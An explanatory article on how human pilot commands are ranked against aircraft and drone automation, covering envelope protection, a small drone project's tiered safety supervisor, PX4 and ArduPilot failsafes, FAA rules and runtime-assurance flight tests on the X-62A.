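# Human pilot override of autonomous flight systems: authority levels, disabled safety tiers and the logging of degrading commands

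## The parts of an automated aircraft and what overriding them means

A pilot override is a human command that takes precedence over an aircraft's automation. The automation may be an autopilot holding an altitude, a set of limits in the flight-control software, or the routine that flies a drone home when its radio link fails. The pilot may be in a cockpit or on the ground with a hand controller. Engineers have to decide in advance what happens when the pilot's command conflicts with the software.

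The law for crewed aircraft largely assumes that the pilot can intervene. Section 25.1302 of the US rules for large aeroplanes requires installed equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, points out that such rules are based on a traditional relationship in which the aircraft is a tool and the pilot is responsible for its safe operation. The paper also cites figures that show why designers keep the pilot's power to intervene. Among major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe, equipment malfunction was a threat in 55%, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction.

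### From the stick to the control surface

In older aircraft, cables, pulleys and hydraulic pipes connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the connection is electronic, and sensors at the stick convert its movement into a signal. The flight-control computers use that signal and measurements of airspeed, attitude and acceleration to calculate how far each surface should move. Electronics at the surface then drive an actuator until a position sensor shows that the surface has reached the calculated angle.

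The control law is the formula that converts stick movement into control surface movement, and the two need not be proportional. On an Airbus A330 in normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the multiple of gravity that the occupants feel, and the same pull commands the same load factor at any speed. Moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. The computers calculate the surface angles needed to produce what the pilot commands, so even "manual" flight, with the autopilot off, depends on software.

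On many fly-by-wire aircraft, pilots can move the control surfaces only through that software, so manufacturers install several computers in parallel and provide simpler control laws for when some of them fail. The simplest electronic law on an Airbus, direct law, restores a direct relationship between the stick and the control surfaces and removes all the protections.

Small multirotor drones have no control surfaces. The pilot uses the stick to command a tilt, a rotation or a speed, and the flight controller adjusts the motors to achieve it. According to Neogi and colleagues, every electric vertical-take-off design currently proposed, including air taxis, also uses indirect flight control.

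### Autopilot, envelope protection and failsafe

The pilot sets a target for the autopilot, such as a heading, an altitude or a whole route. The autopilot then steers the aircraft by generating the commands that the pilot would otherwise give by hand.

Envelope protection acts near the edges of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. It has no target, and it acts on the autopilot's commands as well as the pilot's. Airbus's stall protection, for example, responds when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air approaches the value at which the wing would lose its lift. The computers then cap the angle that the stick can command and disconnect the autopilot if it is flying. A related function sets the engines to full go-around thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers. Manufacturers differ on whether the pilot can override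 a protection. Airbus in normal law uses hard limits, which hold however hard the pilot pulls on the stick, while the Boeing 777 has soft limits, which resist the pilot but can be exceeded with enough force.

A drone failsafe is a prepared response to a fault. Typical triggers are a lost radio link, a low battery or a lost position fix. Typical responses are to hover, fly back to the take-off point (usually called return-to-launch, or RTL), land, or stop the motors. The response has to be set beforehand because the pilot may be out of contact when the fault occurs. An article in War on the Rocks about the US Air Force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft describes this as the traditional arrangement, in which an aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows pre-approved actions that its operators know in advance.

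### Four acts that go by the name of override

Pilots can oppose all this machinery in several ways, and the ways leave the aircraft in quite different states.

The mildest override is to steer against the automation while it stays on. If a 777 pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force. The protection stays active after the pilot eases off.

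When pilots disconnect a function, they switch it off and take over its job. More stays on than people expect. Disconnecting the autopilot of an Airbus, for example, leaves normal law and all its protections in force, so the pilot flies by hand within the same limits as before.

A pilot can also select a lower mode, which switches the flight-control system to a simpler set of functions. Airliners mostly enter their lower control laws because of failures, though pilot actions can also cause this. On a drone, the pilot can often use an ordinary switch on the hand controller to change from a mode that holds the aircraft's position to one that only keeps it level and lets it drift with the wind.

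Lastly, the pilot may disarm a safety limit, such as an altitude ceiling or a geofence (a virtual boundary that the aircraft must not cross). This leaves the mode and the autopilot unchanged, so nothing looks different until the aircraft reaches the point where the limit would have acted. Drone operators also use "disarm" to mean switching the motors off. An order that stops the motors at once is a kill command.

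These acts can overlap, because a change of mode can also remove a protection. One version of Airbus's alternate law, a reduced control law that takes effect after certain failures, has no bank-angle protection, so an aircraft that enters it loses that limit even though nobody chose to disarm it. A designer who wants to let pilots select worse modes but never remove certain limits therefore has to make those limits independent of the mode.

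### Project Ghost

Project Ghost, a small open-source drone project, does this in writing. Its *ADR-0001 — HAL First* mentions in passing that it is a personal project. The goal in its *ADR-0000 — Vision* (2026) is a drone that navigates unknown places without GPS, using a camera and inertial sensors (which measure rotation and acceleration), on hardware that costs about 150 US dollars.

An architecture decision record (ADR) is a common format among software engineers for writing down a design choice, the reasons for it and the alternatives they rejected. *Architecture Decision Records*, Project Ghost's index of its ADRs, requires each record to cover one decision and stay unchanged once accepted, so a change of mind needs a new record. The project's rules on pilots are in *ADR-0009 — Autonomy Under Uncertainty*, accepted on 4 June 2026.

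Project Ghost is useful here as an example of clear design, but it is not an authority on aviation practice. In June 2026 it listed its first phase, a simulator with telemetry and manual control, as in progress. Stabilisation, position estimation, mapping, planning, autonomous navigation and real hardware were all pending, so most of what follows was a specification, and no physical drone had flown under it. The software had run a short closed-loop demonstration and passed 1,653 tests. It also checked five formal properties on recorded runs. None concerns a pilot's override, though one is that the program takes only conservative actions while its predictions are drifting away from its observations.

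### The four tiers

Project Ghost divides flight control into tiers, each with its own authority over the motors. The design record describes a "three-tier" stack, but its table has four rows, so the count is right only if the supervisor is excluded.

T0, the safety supervisor, is always active. It checks every command, whoever sent it, and can veto any of them. It can order a stop or a kill but cannot otherwise move the aircraft.

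T1, the reflex layer, keeps the drone stable. It controls attitude and rotation rates, and it can roughly hold position by dead reckoning (adding measured movement to the last known position). It runs all the time and uses no camera data.

T2, the reactive layer, contains short prepared behaviours, such as hovering, climbing slowly or returning home blind, for when sensing is poor. It uses the current estimate of the drone's position and speed, but no overall map.

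T3, the deliberative layer, plans missions, uses the map and explores. It is in charge only when sensing is normal.

T0 has the highest authority, and among the other three tiers, a lower number means a simpler function. These tiers are separate from the layers in Project Ghost's *System Architecture* (2026), which are numbered 0 to 7, with layer 0 as the hardware interface. The same document places the whole system on top of an existing autopilot, such as PX4 or ArduPilot, once the system reaches real hardware.

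### Why authority moves down as sensing worsens

Each tier needs more information than the one below it. A planner needs a reliable map and an accurate position on it; if the position is off by three metres, a route that looks clear may lead into a wall. Hovering needs only a recent estimate of motion, and keeping level needs the inertial sensors but not the camera. As sensing fails, T3 is the first to lose the information it needs, followed by each lower tier in turn, and the design gives control to the highest tier that can still do its job.

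The software has to track how reliable its information is. Project Ghost's *ADR-0008 — Perception Failure Modes and Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives every estimate one of four labels: valid, degraded, stale or invalid. A combined estimate takes the worst label among its inputs, so a degraded input cannot produce an estimate labeled valid. Measured conditions then determine which of a fixed list of perception modes the drone is in. The list began with seven modes, and Project Ghost's *ADR-0010 — Revised Perception Mode Catalog and Parameter Coupling Discipline* (2026) added an eighth, for aggressive motion, on the same day.

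| Perception mode | Trigger (default values) | Tier in charge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | All estimates valid for 0.2 s | T3 | Fly the mission |
| Low texture | Fewer than 30 trackable points in the image for 0.5 s, or points lost too quickly | T2 | Slow to 0.5 m/s; continue if the last known map shows a clear path, otherwise hover and request a new plan |
| Low light | Image too dark, or camera gain stuck at maximum | T2 | Stop and hold position; after 5 s climb slowly in search of texture |
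| Inertial sensor saturation | Any axis at 90% of its range for 0.05 s | T1 with T0 | Stop rotating; kill the motors if saturation lasts more than 1 s |
| Visual-inertial tracking lost | No visual update for 0.2 s, or five updates in a row that fail a consistency check | T2 | Hover by dead reckoning for 3 s, then try to return blind; descend if the position error grows too large |
| Ambiguous map | Two remembered places match the view almost equally well for 0.5 s | T2 | Stop updating the map; look for a familiar landmark |
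| Aggressive motion | Fast rotation or hard acceleration for 0.2 s while a perception source reports trouble | T2 | Cap rotation and acceleration; continue the mission |
| Perception dead | Low texture, low light and lost tracking together, or no valid estimate from any source | T1 with T0 | Descend at 0.5 m/s; cut thrust 0.3 m above take-off height |

The condition for leaving a degraded mode is stricter than the one for entering it. The drone enters low-texture mode when it has fewer than 30 trackable points and leaves only after it has had at least 45 for a fifth of a second, which stops it from switching rapidly back and forth between tiers. Users may adjust the numbers for a particular test, but not which tier is in charge or what kind of response follows. Project Ghost calls the trigger values "starting points, not promises" and expects some of the responses, including the blind return,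 to need revision after trials.

### The three override rules

A pilot's input normally ranks with T2 in this scheme, but an explicit kill or return-to-launch command raises it to T0. Project Ghost sets out three rules for what the pilot can do with that rank.

The first rule is "Pilot input never re-enables a tier the safety supervisor has disabled." Suppose the camera has lost track of its surroundings and the planner is off. The pilot can fly by hand but cannot turn the planner back on, and it stays off until sensing recovers. The rule still lets the pilot disconnect the automation, but prevents the pilot from handing the aircraft back to automation that is no longer fit to fly it.

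The second rule is that pilot input cannot disarm the safety invariants, the conditions that must hold at all times, such as the altitude ceiling and the geofence. T0 checks every command against them on its way to the motors, in every perception mode, so the pilot cannot remove a limit by dropping to a lower mode. The developer openly accepts that the system therefore cannot offer a "trust me, disable safety" setting.

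The third rule instead lets a pilot force the drone into a worse mode. The system complies and logs the event, along with the perception mode and the quality of the estimates at that moment. The example in the record is an aggressive manoeuvre in low texture. The pilot in this case is steering rather than selecting a mode, but hard steering with poor sensing triggers the aggressive-motion mode. According to the record, the developer wanted these events logged because people who take over a partly automated aircraft do so under stress and often make matters worse.

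The third rule gained exceptions in less than a day. Project Ghost's *ADR-0011 — T0 Safety Vetoes Over Pilot Input* (2026), also accepted on 4 June, lists a few commands that the supervisor refuses, delays or reduces in particular perception modes. The drone still obeys and records every other degrading command.

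## How a pilot's command is ranked against automatic control

Project Ghost's three rules limit what a pilot may command. The software also needs a step called arbitration to select which command reaches the actuators (the motors or control surfaces that move the aircraft) when the pilot and automatic functions issue different commands at the same time.

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, has a web page called *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* that runs the same code in a browser as the drone runs in the air. The user enters an intended mode, which is the mode that the pilot, the ground station or a script has commanded, and adds conditions such as a lost link. The page then shows the action the drone would take, which differs from the intended mode whenever a failsafe overrides the command.

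### Three ranks a pilot can hold

A designer can rank the pilot's commands above all automatic control. PX4's Manual mode for fixed-wing drones does this by sending them through a separate safety processor, bypassing the main flight computer. According to PX4's *Manual Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, this is the only mode that bypasses the flight computer, and it does so to keep the pilot in control of the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder if the computer's software malfunctions. The drawback is that the flight computer cannot stop a pilot's mistake from reaching the control surfaces. Such a mode also suits only aircraft that a person can fly unaided, which rules out most multirotors because nobody can balance four motors by hand.

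A pilot can instead rank above the autopilot but below the protections. In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, Atkins (2009) described a version in which the human has final authority until the vehicle faces a "grave risk". The automation then takes over, but only to restore a safe state. The system must monitor the vehicle, predict near-term risk, work out how to reduce it and warn the operator if there is time. Atkins applied the idea to damaged aircraft and to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

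The automation in this scheme takes over just in time, so the design depends heavily on its predictions. If it acts too early, it interrupts a pilot who had the situation under control, and if it acts too late, it may not save the aircraft. Airbus's hard limits give the pilot a similar rank without a takeover, because they cap the pilot's command while the pilot keeps flying.

Project Ghost chose a third rank, which places the pilot level with one of its automated tiers.

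### Project Ghost's two ranks for the same pilot

Stick input normally has the same rank as T2, the tier of short prepared behaviours, and the supervisor can veto it. Equal rank does not determine what happens when the pilot pushes the stick forward while a T2 routine is holding the drone in place. The third override rule largely resolves this conflict in the pilot's favour, because the drone complies even when doing so puts it in a worse mode.

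Raising a kill command to T0 is straightforward, because T0 can stop the motors itself. Giving a return-to-launch command the same rank is less straightforward, because T0 cannot steer and a lower tier has to fly the drone home. The higher rank probably lets the command interrupt whatever the drone is doing, while T2 or T3 steers. The return would then still depend on the estimates those tiers use. The project's later list of vetoes also covers some return commands.

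Project Ghost considered ranking the pilot above the supervisor but rejected the idea for two reasons. First, "real pilots make wrong calls under stress", which the design record describes as the whole reason for autonomy. Second, the supervisor's limits follow from the airframe and its surroundings, which a pilot's intentions don't change.

The argument from stress is incomplete, because designers make wrong calls too. Neogi and colleagues cite figures on pilots who prevented catastrophes when no checklist covered the malfunction, and these are evidence against it. The argument from the airframe is stronger, though it fits some limits better than others. Sending the motors a value that is not a number is unsafe whatever the pilot intends, and the supervisor always rejects such commands. A geofence, by contrast, is a setting that somebody chose for that mission before the flight. When the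 supervisor enforces it against the pilot, that earlier decision outranks the one the pilot makes during the flight.

### How PX4 ranks a failsafe against a pilot

In PX4, whether a pilot can override a failsafe depends on which failsafe is active, how far it has progressed and which control the pilot uses. PX4's official *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* documentation describes the failsafe sequence. PX4 lists version 1.18 as its current stable release.

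The failsafe for a lost radio link triggers when a set time has passed since the drone last received a signal from the pilot's controller. Until then, the drone keeps flying with the last known stick position, so PX4 tells operators to keep this timeout short.

Most failsafes then put the drone into Hold mode for a delay that the operator sets. A multirotor hovers and a fixed-wing drone circles. The delay gives the pilot time to notice the problem and overrule the planned response, usually by selecting another flight mode on the radio controller or the ground station. Moving the sticks during the delay does not overrule the response. If the operator sets the delay to zero, the response starts at once.

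When the delay ends, PX4 carries out the configured action, and some actions continue even if the fault clears. For example, an operator can configure the drone to return or land when a satellite-navigation receiver fails. If the fault clears while the drone is still holding, the drone resumes what it was doing, but once the return or landing has started, it continues.

If several failsafes are active together, PX4 takes the most severe action among them. In increasing order of severity, the possible actions are:

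- ignore the fault
- warn the user
- hold
- return
- land
- disarm, which stops the motors
- terminate the flight, which turns off all the controllers and sets every output to a preset value that can, for instance, release a parachute

An operator might choose Return for a lost radio and Land for a lost ground-station link. If both links fail, the drone lands. (The official documentation uses the same example but mistakenly calls it a loss of radio and GPS.) PX4 introduced the hold delay and the severity rule in version 1.14 to simplify what happens when a second failsafe starts during the first.

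Ranking actions by severity makes the software's response easy to predict, because the software never has to compare faults. But the ranking ignores the drone's location, so landing outranks returning even when the drone is over a lake.

A pilot who overrides one failsafe is still subject to the others. For example, the development version of PX4 adds an inner boundary, the contingency geofence, which normally triggers a mild response such as Hold. The outer boundary can trigger a harsher response, up to termination. A pilot whose drone crosses the inner boundary can take over by switching modes, but crossing the outer one still triggers the more severe response. While the inner boundary is in force, PX4 also refuses a ground-station command to fly to a point beyond it. It checks only the destination, so the path to a permitted point may still cross the boundary.

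The operator's settings can change the whole ranking. For many of these failsafes, including both geofences, the operator can set the action to "none", which leaves no automatic action for the pilot to override.

### When moving the sticks does not take control

When no failsafe is active, the pilot of a multirotor can interrupt an automatic mode by moving the sticks. The drone then switches to Position mode or, if it has no position estimate, to Altitude mode, which holds only its height.

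Up to version 1.17, PX4 detected a pilot override by how far the stick was from its centre. Version 1.18 uses the speed of the movement instead, so that a stick the pilot is holding or has trimmed slightly off centre no longer triggers an override by accident. By default, moving a stick through half its travel in about half a second is enough to take control, according to PX4's *Hold Mode (Multicopter)*.

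Stick input does not always give the pilot control. The pilot may move the stick too slowly or hold it still, or the operator may have switched the function off. Stick takeover works only on multirotors and on vertical-take-off aircraft while they hover, so it is unavailable in fixed-wing flight. A failsafe can also block the sticks, as it does during the hold delay. Earlier PX4 documentation listed only a critically low battery as such an exception, but the current wording covers any failsafe state that prevents a takeover.

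These exceptions guard against accidental input, but they can surprise a pilot. If a pilot grabs the sticks in alarm during the hold delay, the drone keeps hovering, and the pilot has to remember to use the mode switch.

An update to PX4 can also change the pilot's rank without the operator noticing. If the operator had switched stick takeover off, upgrading the drone to version 1.18 keeps it off. But loading a settings file from version 1.17 onto a new or reset drone leaves stick takeover on, because the setting has a new name and PX4 does not apply the old one from the file.

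In PX4, whether a pilot's command to stop the motors overrides automatic control depends on the switch. The kill switch stops them immediately, so a flying drone falls. The pilot has five seconds to reverse the command before the drone disarms. The arm/disarm switch also stops the motors, but in flight it works only in hand-flown modes such as Stabilized, which levels the drone without holding its height or position. In Position mode and the automatic modes, PX4 ignores that switch until the drone has landed. Operators can also enable a stick gesture that kills the motors, and the only way to reverse that command is to restart the flight controller.

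### Radio loss, position loss and a pilot command

The rules are easier to follow with an example. A pilot is flying a quadcopter in Position mode with a radio controller, and a colleague is watching a ground station that has its own data link. The operator has set a radio timeout of 0.5 seconds, a hold delay of 5 seconds and Return as the response to a lost radio signal. These numbers are illustrative.

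| Time | Event | What the drone does | What the people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The radio signal stops | Flies on with the last stick position | Change mode from the ground station |
| 0.5 s | The timeout expires | Hovers in Hold mode | Choose a different response from the ground station |
| 5.5 s | The hold delay ends | Starts to fly home | In most cases, still change mode from the ground station |
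| 20 s | All position estimates become invalid | Gives up the return and descends | Select only modes that need no position |
| 25 s | The radio signal comes back | Continues to descend until the pilot acts | Select Altitude mode and fly back by eye |

At 20 seconds, the drone works through a list of fallback modes. Return needs a valid global position and a known home point. Land needs at least a local position, measured from the drone's own starting point. Descend needs no position estimate, so it is the only mode left.

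At 25 seconds, the pilot's command succeeds only if the drone has the information that command requires. PX4 refuses Hold because a flying drone cannot enter that mode without a global position, much as Project Ghost's tiers lose control when their estimates fail. Altitude mode needs a height estimate but no position, so the pilot can use it to stop the descent and steer. The pilot's rank does not block either command.

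If the radio still works when the position estimate fails, a drone that the pilot is flying in Position mode switches to Altitude mode, or to Stabilized mode if it has no height estimate either. The pilot immediately has to correct for the wind by hand. If the radio has failed too, the drone descends automatically. An operator can run both sequences in PX4's simulation before flying.

### Override force and automation categories in crewed aircraft

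An airliner pilot can push directly against a control that the autopilot is moving. The US rule 14 CFR 25.1329 deals with this case for large aeroplanes. It applies to the flight guidance system, which includes the autopilot and the autothrust (which sets engine power).

The current eCFR text of *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires quick-disengagement controls within easy reach of each pilot, on the control wheels for the autopilot and on the thrust levers for the autothrust. Pilots may also override either system by force without disengaging it first. The autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls, and the same rule covers the autothrust when the crew applies one to the thrust levers. The crew must also be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrust is operating.

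The rule requires a safe outcome when a pilot pushes against the autopilot, but manufacturers can choose how to achieve it and do not have to make the autopilot disconnect.

The aircraft may lurch if the autopilot disengages while a pilot is pushing on the controls. The rule therefore limits transients, which are disturbances not caused by the crew's inputs or the surrounding conditions. In normal conditions, disengagement is allowed to cause only a minor transient that the crew can handle easily. In rare or abnormal conditions, it is allowed to cause a significant one, possibly with non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill or strength. Each pilot must also get a visual and an audible warning when the autopilot disengages.

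Section 25.1329 applies to flight guidance and not to the protections in the flight-control laws, such as Airbus's hard limits.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also proposed a vocabulary for dividing work between pilots and automation. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies this vocabulary to individual tasks because the FAA considers broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" unhelpful for setting requirements. The framework is a first step towards such requirements but does not create any.

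| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

The pilot and the automation can conflict over who performs a task only when both can do it, as in the supervised and alternative categories. In the autonomous category, there is no pilot command to rank. Because nobody can step in, the FAA expects such automation to identify and carry out the right behaviour in every possible condition. It also warns that pilots, who traditionally handle situations the designer did not foresee, may find that difficult or impossible once a task is autonomous.

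One aircraft can have tasks in several categories. Balancing a multirotor's motors is an autonomous task under these definitions, even when the pilot steers by hand.

Embraer's automatic take-off system for the E195-E2 airliner gives the pilots and the software separate tasks. Brazil's civil aviation agency certified the system in November 2026, and Embraer describes it as the first of its kind approved for a commercial aircraft. The pilots start it by advancing the thrust levers to the take-off position, the news site AVweb reported. The software then controls pitch and bank during the take-off and initial climb, while the pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway. The two sets of commands conflict only if a pilot tries to change the pitch or bank while the software is controlling it.

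Embraer automated this task to make it more consistent. Pilots vary in how they lift the nose, and with less variation the aircraft could carry more fuel or payload from short runways. A pilot who took over halfway through would bring some of that variation back, so regulators have reason to examine how an intervention affects the take-off distance. The FAA had not yet approved the system when Brazil did. In October 2026 it proposed extra conditions, because its existing standards assume that a pilot flies the take-off by hand. The proposed conditions address variations in the speed at which the nose lifts, which can result from sensor errors and system tolerances.

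### When the winning command is out of date

A ranking works only if the commands it compares are current. ArduPilot, another open-source drone autopilot, had a long-standing fault that broke this condition.

Some ArduPilot users fly with a joystick connected to the ground station and keep a radio controller switched on. Each channel of the radio carries one control, such as a stick axis or a switch. ArduPilot's *RC Input (aka Pilot Input)* describes a message that the ground station can use to set the values of those channels, and the joystick then takes the place of the radio.

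A post on ArduPilot's forum, *If using joystick and regular RC, don't override the flight mode*, describes a fault that occurs when the joystick's link fails. The software falls back to the radio without checking whether the radio's values are fresh. If the radio is also out of range, the drone briefly acts on the last values it received, however old they are. Old stick values usually do little harm, because the sticks were probably centred. But an old value on the flight-mode channel can change the mode, and one on a switch channel can trigger a function the pilot didn't request. The post, which came out of testing for ArduPilot 4.7, advises pilots not to control the flight mode or the auxiliary switches from a joystick.

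One user described two incidents in reply. In the first, control passed to a joystick whose return-to-launch switch was in the wrong position, and the aircraft unexpectedly began to fly home. In the second, a large quadplane (a winged drone with lifting rotors) lost its radio signal and fell back to a joystick whose arm/disarm switch was in the wrong position. The motors stopped about 20 metres up and the aircraft crashed. The remedy in both cases was to check every switch position at each handover, which was laborious.

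These incidents have a slightly different cause from the fault in the post. The joystick was probably sending fresh signals, but its switches were in positions that nobody had chosen for that moment. Project Ghost's supervisor treats a command more than 200 milliseconds old as a safety violation and responds with a stop or a kill. Such a check would catch the old radio values but miss a forgotten switch, because the controller keeps transmitting the switch's position.

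PX4 can also rank several controllers. *Manual Control* lists settings that put the radio first, put the joysticks first, or keep whichever source the drone detected first. The failsafe for lost manual control does not start while a permitted backup is available. A higher-ranked controller can take over as soon as its signal becomes valid, so its switches need checking before someone turns it on. The sticks are less of a problem under version 1.18's speed rule, because a stationary stick does not interrupt an automatic mode.

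An ArduPilot contributor has proposed dividing the channels between the ground station and the radio. A new message format lets the ground station mark the channels it controls, so a joystick can steer while the radio keeps control of the flight mode and switches. The format is now part of MAVLink, the protocol that carries messages between drones and ground stations, and the contributor planned to add support for it to ArduPilot.

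## How automatic limits change a pilot's command

Even when the authority ranking puts the pilot in control, software can still change the pilot's command before it reaches the actuators, as Airbus's stall protection does. The general method is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks a less trusted controller, human or machine, and intervenes when safety is at risk.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the monitor as a function with two inputs and one output:

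*actual command* = F(*state*, *desired command*)

The state is a list of numbers such as position, speed and attitude. The desired command comes from the pilot or the autopilot, and the actual command goes to the aircraft. F must keep the aircraft within its limits. Subject to that, it should change the desired command as little as possible, so the two commands are identical when the desired command would not take the aircraft past a limit.

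F does not depend on who sent the command or why, so the same monitor can supervise a student pilot or a neural network, and engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again. Project Ghost's supervisor follows the same principle.

### The constraint set and the safe set

The constraint set contains every state in which the aircraft is within all its limits at that moment. For a drone with a geofence ahead, that means every position on the near side of the fence, at any speed.

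A vehicle can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, which contains all states that meet the limits now, but no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which a given control rule, such as full braking, keeps the vehicle within its limits from then on.

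The set is safe because it is forward invariant under a control rule, which means an aircraft that starts inside the set and follows the rule never leaves it. The monitor only has to apply the rule before the aircraft leaves the set, so it doesn't need to predict what the pilot will do next.

Take a drone flying straight at a fence at speed *v*, with a maximum braking rate *a*. Braking to a stop takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the drone covers *v*²/2*a* metres. If the fence is *d* metres away, the drone is safe while

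*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

With *d* = 8 m and *a* = 4 m/s², the right-hand side is 64, so the highest safe speed is 8 m/s. A drone approaching at 6 m/s needs 4.5 m to stop. The monitor can pass the pilot's commands through unchanged until the drone is 4.5 m from the fence, and must then brake fully whatever the pilot commands. During braking, each metre of travel reduces both sides of the inequality by 8, so the condition holds until the drone stops at the fence.

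A real drone needs more room to stop. If the motors respond 0.2 seconds late, the drone travels another 1.2 m before it starts to slow, and the monitor has to act at 5.7 m. If a tailwind cuts the braking rate to 3 m/s², the stopping distance alone rises to 6 m. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. Designers can add a margin, but every extra metre takes away airspace that the pilot could have used safely.

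The safe set for a straight fence can be written in one line of algebra, but engineers often can't write such a formula for an aircraft that can bank, climb and turn. They can instead choose a backup manoeuvre in advance and have the computer repeatedly simulate it from the aircraft's current state. That state is safe if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a hover or, for a fixed-wing aircraft, a circle over clear ground. The prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs, and the computer usually checks only a series of points along the path.

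### Switching to a backup or blending with the pilot

The simplest monitor passes the pilot's command through unchanged until the aircraft nears the edge of the safe set, then switches completely to the backup manoeuvre. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify.

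Switching between the pilot and the backup can be abrupt. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, a pilot who keeps pushing towards the limit can also make it switch rapidly back and forth. A latch prevents this repeated switching by holding the backup on until a stated release condition is met.

A crude backup also makes the monitor overcautious. An earlier design for self-driving cars responded to a missed obstacle by stopping the car completely. In Bansal and colleagues' new design, the safety layer sends the violated limits back to the driving software so that it can produce another plan. The safety layer overrides the software only if the new plan is also unsafe. A warning gives a pilot a similar second chance, though people need more time than software to produce a new plan.

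Other monitors calculate the safe command closest to the pilot's. In the fence example, such a monitor could slow the drone's approach while still letting the pilot fly sideways. Its output changes smoothly, but the monitor needs more computation because it has to work out how each possible command would change the safety margin.

Blending avoids that calculation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the pilot's command with the backup command in a system called Guardrails:

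*actual command* = (1 − λ) × *pilot's command* + λ × *backup command*

The weight λ sets how much control the backup has, from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. Guardrails calculates λ from *h*, the smallest margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre if it began now. The formula is λ = e^(−β*h*), with λ fixed at 1 if *h* is zero or below. The constant β determines how close to the limit the aircraft can get before the backup has much effect.

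The drone example shows the difference from switching. Suppose the pilot wants to hold 6 m/s, the backup is full braking at 4 m/s², and β is 1 per metre. The margin *h* is then the distance to the fence minus the 4.5 m the drone needs to stop.

| Distance to fence | Margin *h* | λ | Braking with blending | Braking with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 3.5 m | 0.03 | 0.1 m/s² | None |
| 6 m | 1.5 m | 0.22 | 0.9 m/s² | None |
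| 5 m | 0.5 m | 0.61 | 2.4 m/s² | None |
| 4.5 m | 0 m | 1 | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

Each row is for a drone still flying at 6 m/s. On a real approach, blending would already have slowed it, so it could come closer than 4.5 m.

While the pilot tries to hold speed, the margin shrinks at a rate of *v*(1 − λ). As the margin approaches zero, λ approaches 1 and the shrinking stops. If the pilot instead demands full acceleration towards the fence, at the same 4 m/s², the margin shrinks twice as fast, but that rate also falls to zero at the edge. In both cases the drone stays in the safe set and never crosses the fence, provided the model of its braking is correct.

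Blending is smoother than switching, but the pilot loses some authority earlier. At 5 m, the pilot of this drone still has full control with switching, whereas with blending more than half of the command comes from the backup.

### Guardrails on a fighter

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test flight software. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, they flew fourteen test scenarios over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The human pilot flying the aircraft deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails uses control barrier functions, and they know of no earlier use of this mathematics on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

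The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees, to the left or right, whichever was shorter. A level turn moves the aircraft away from a fence without taking it through an altitude limit. To limit load factor, the team used a simpler method than blending, in which the software cut off any command outside the permitted range (0.2 to 4 g in the first test).

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot steered away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the pilot regained full control.

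In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence. For about 25 seconds the pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, but with λ close to 1, the aircraft barely rolled.

Another scenario combined the fence, an altitude floor and the load limit. Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it out of the forbidden area, and returned control when the pilot turned away. The pilot then flew at the fence again with the nose down, and pulled up hard at the floor. Guardrails allowed the pull because it took the aircraft away from the floor, but capped the command at 4 g.

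Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes. The aircraft stayed within the fences and altitude limits throughout, but its measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The software had kept its commands within the limit, and the aircraft overshot because its actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The team could fix this by setting the command limit slightly inside the true one or by modeling the actuators better.

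The aircraft bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control was passing back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A steeper rise in λ would reduce the motion, but the team decided against it because it would leave the pilot less authority near the limit. Guardrails also began to act further from the altitude floor than it needed to.

These are good results for a first trial, and a pilot trying to defeat the system is a demanding test. But five flights are too few to establish how often it would fail in service. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft that flies in still air at zero angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). A monitor enforces only the limits its designers give it. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

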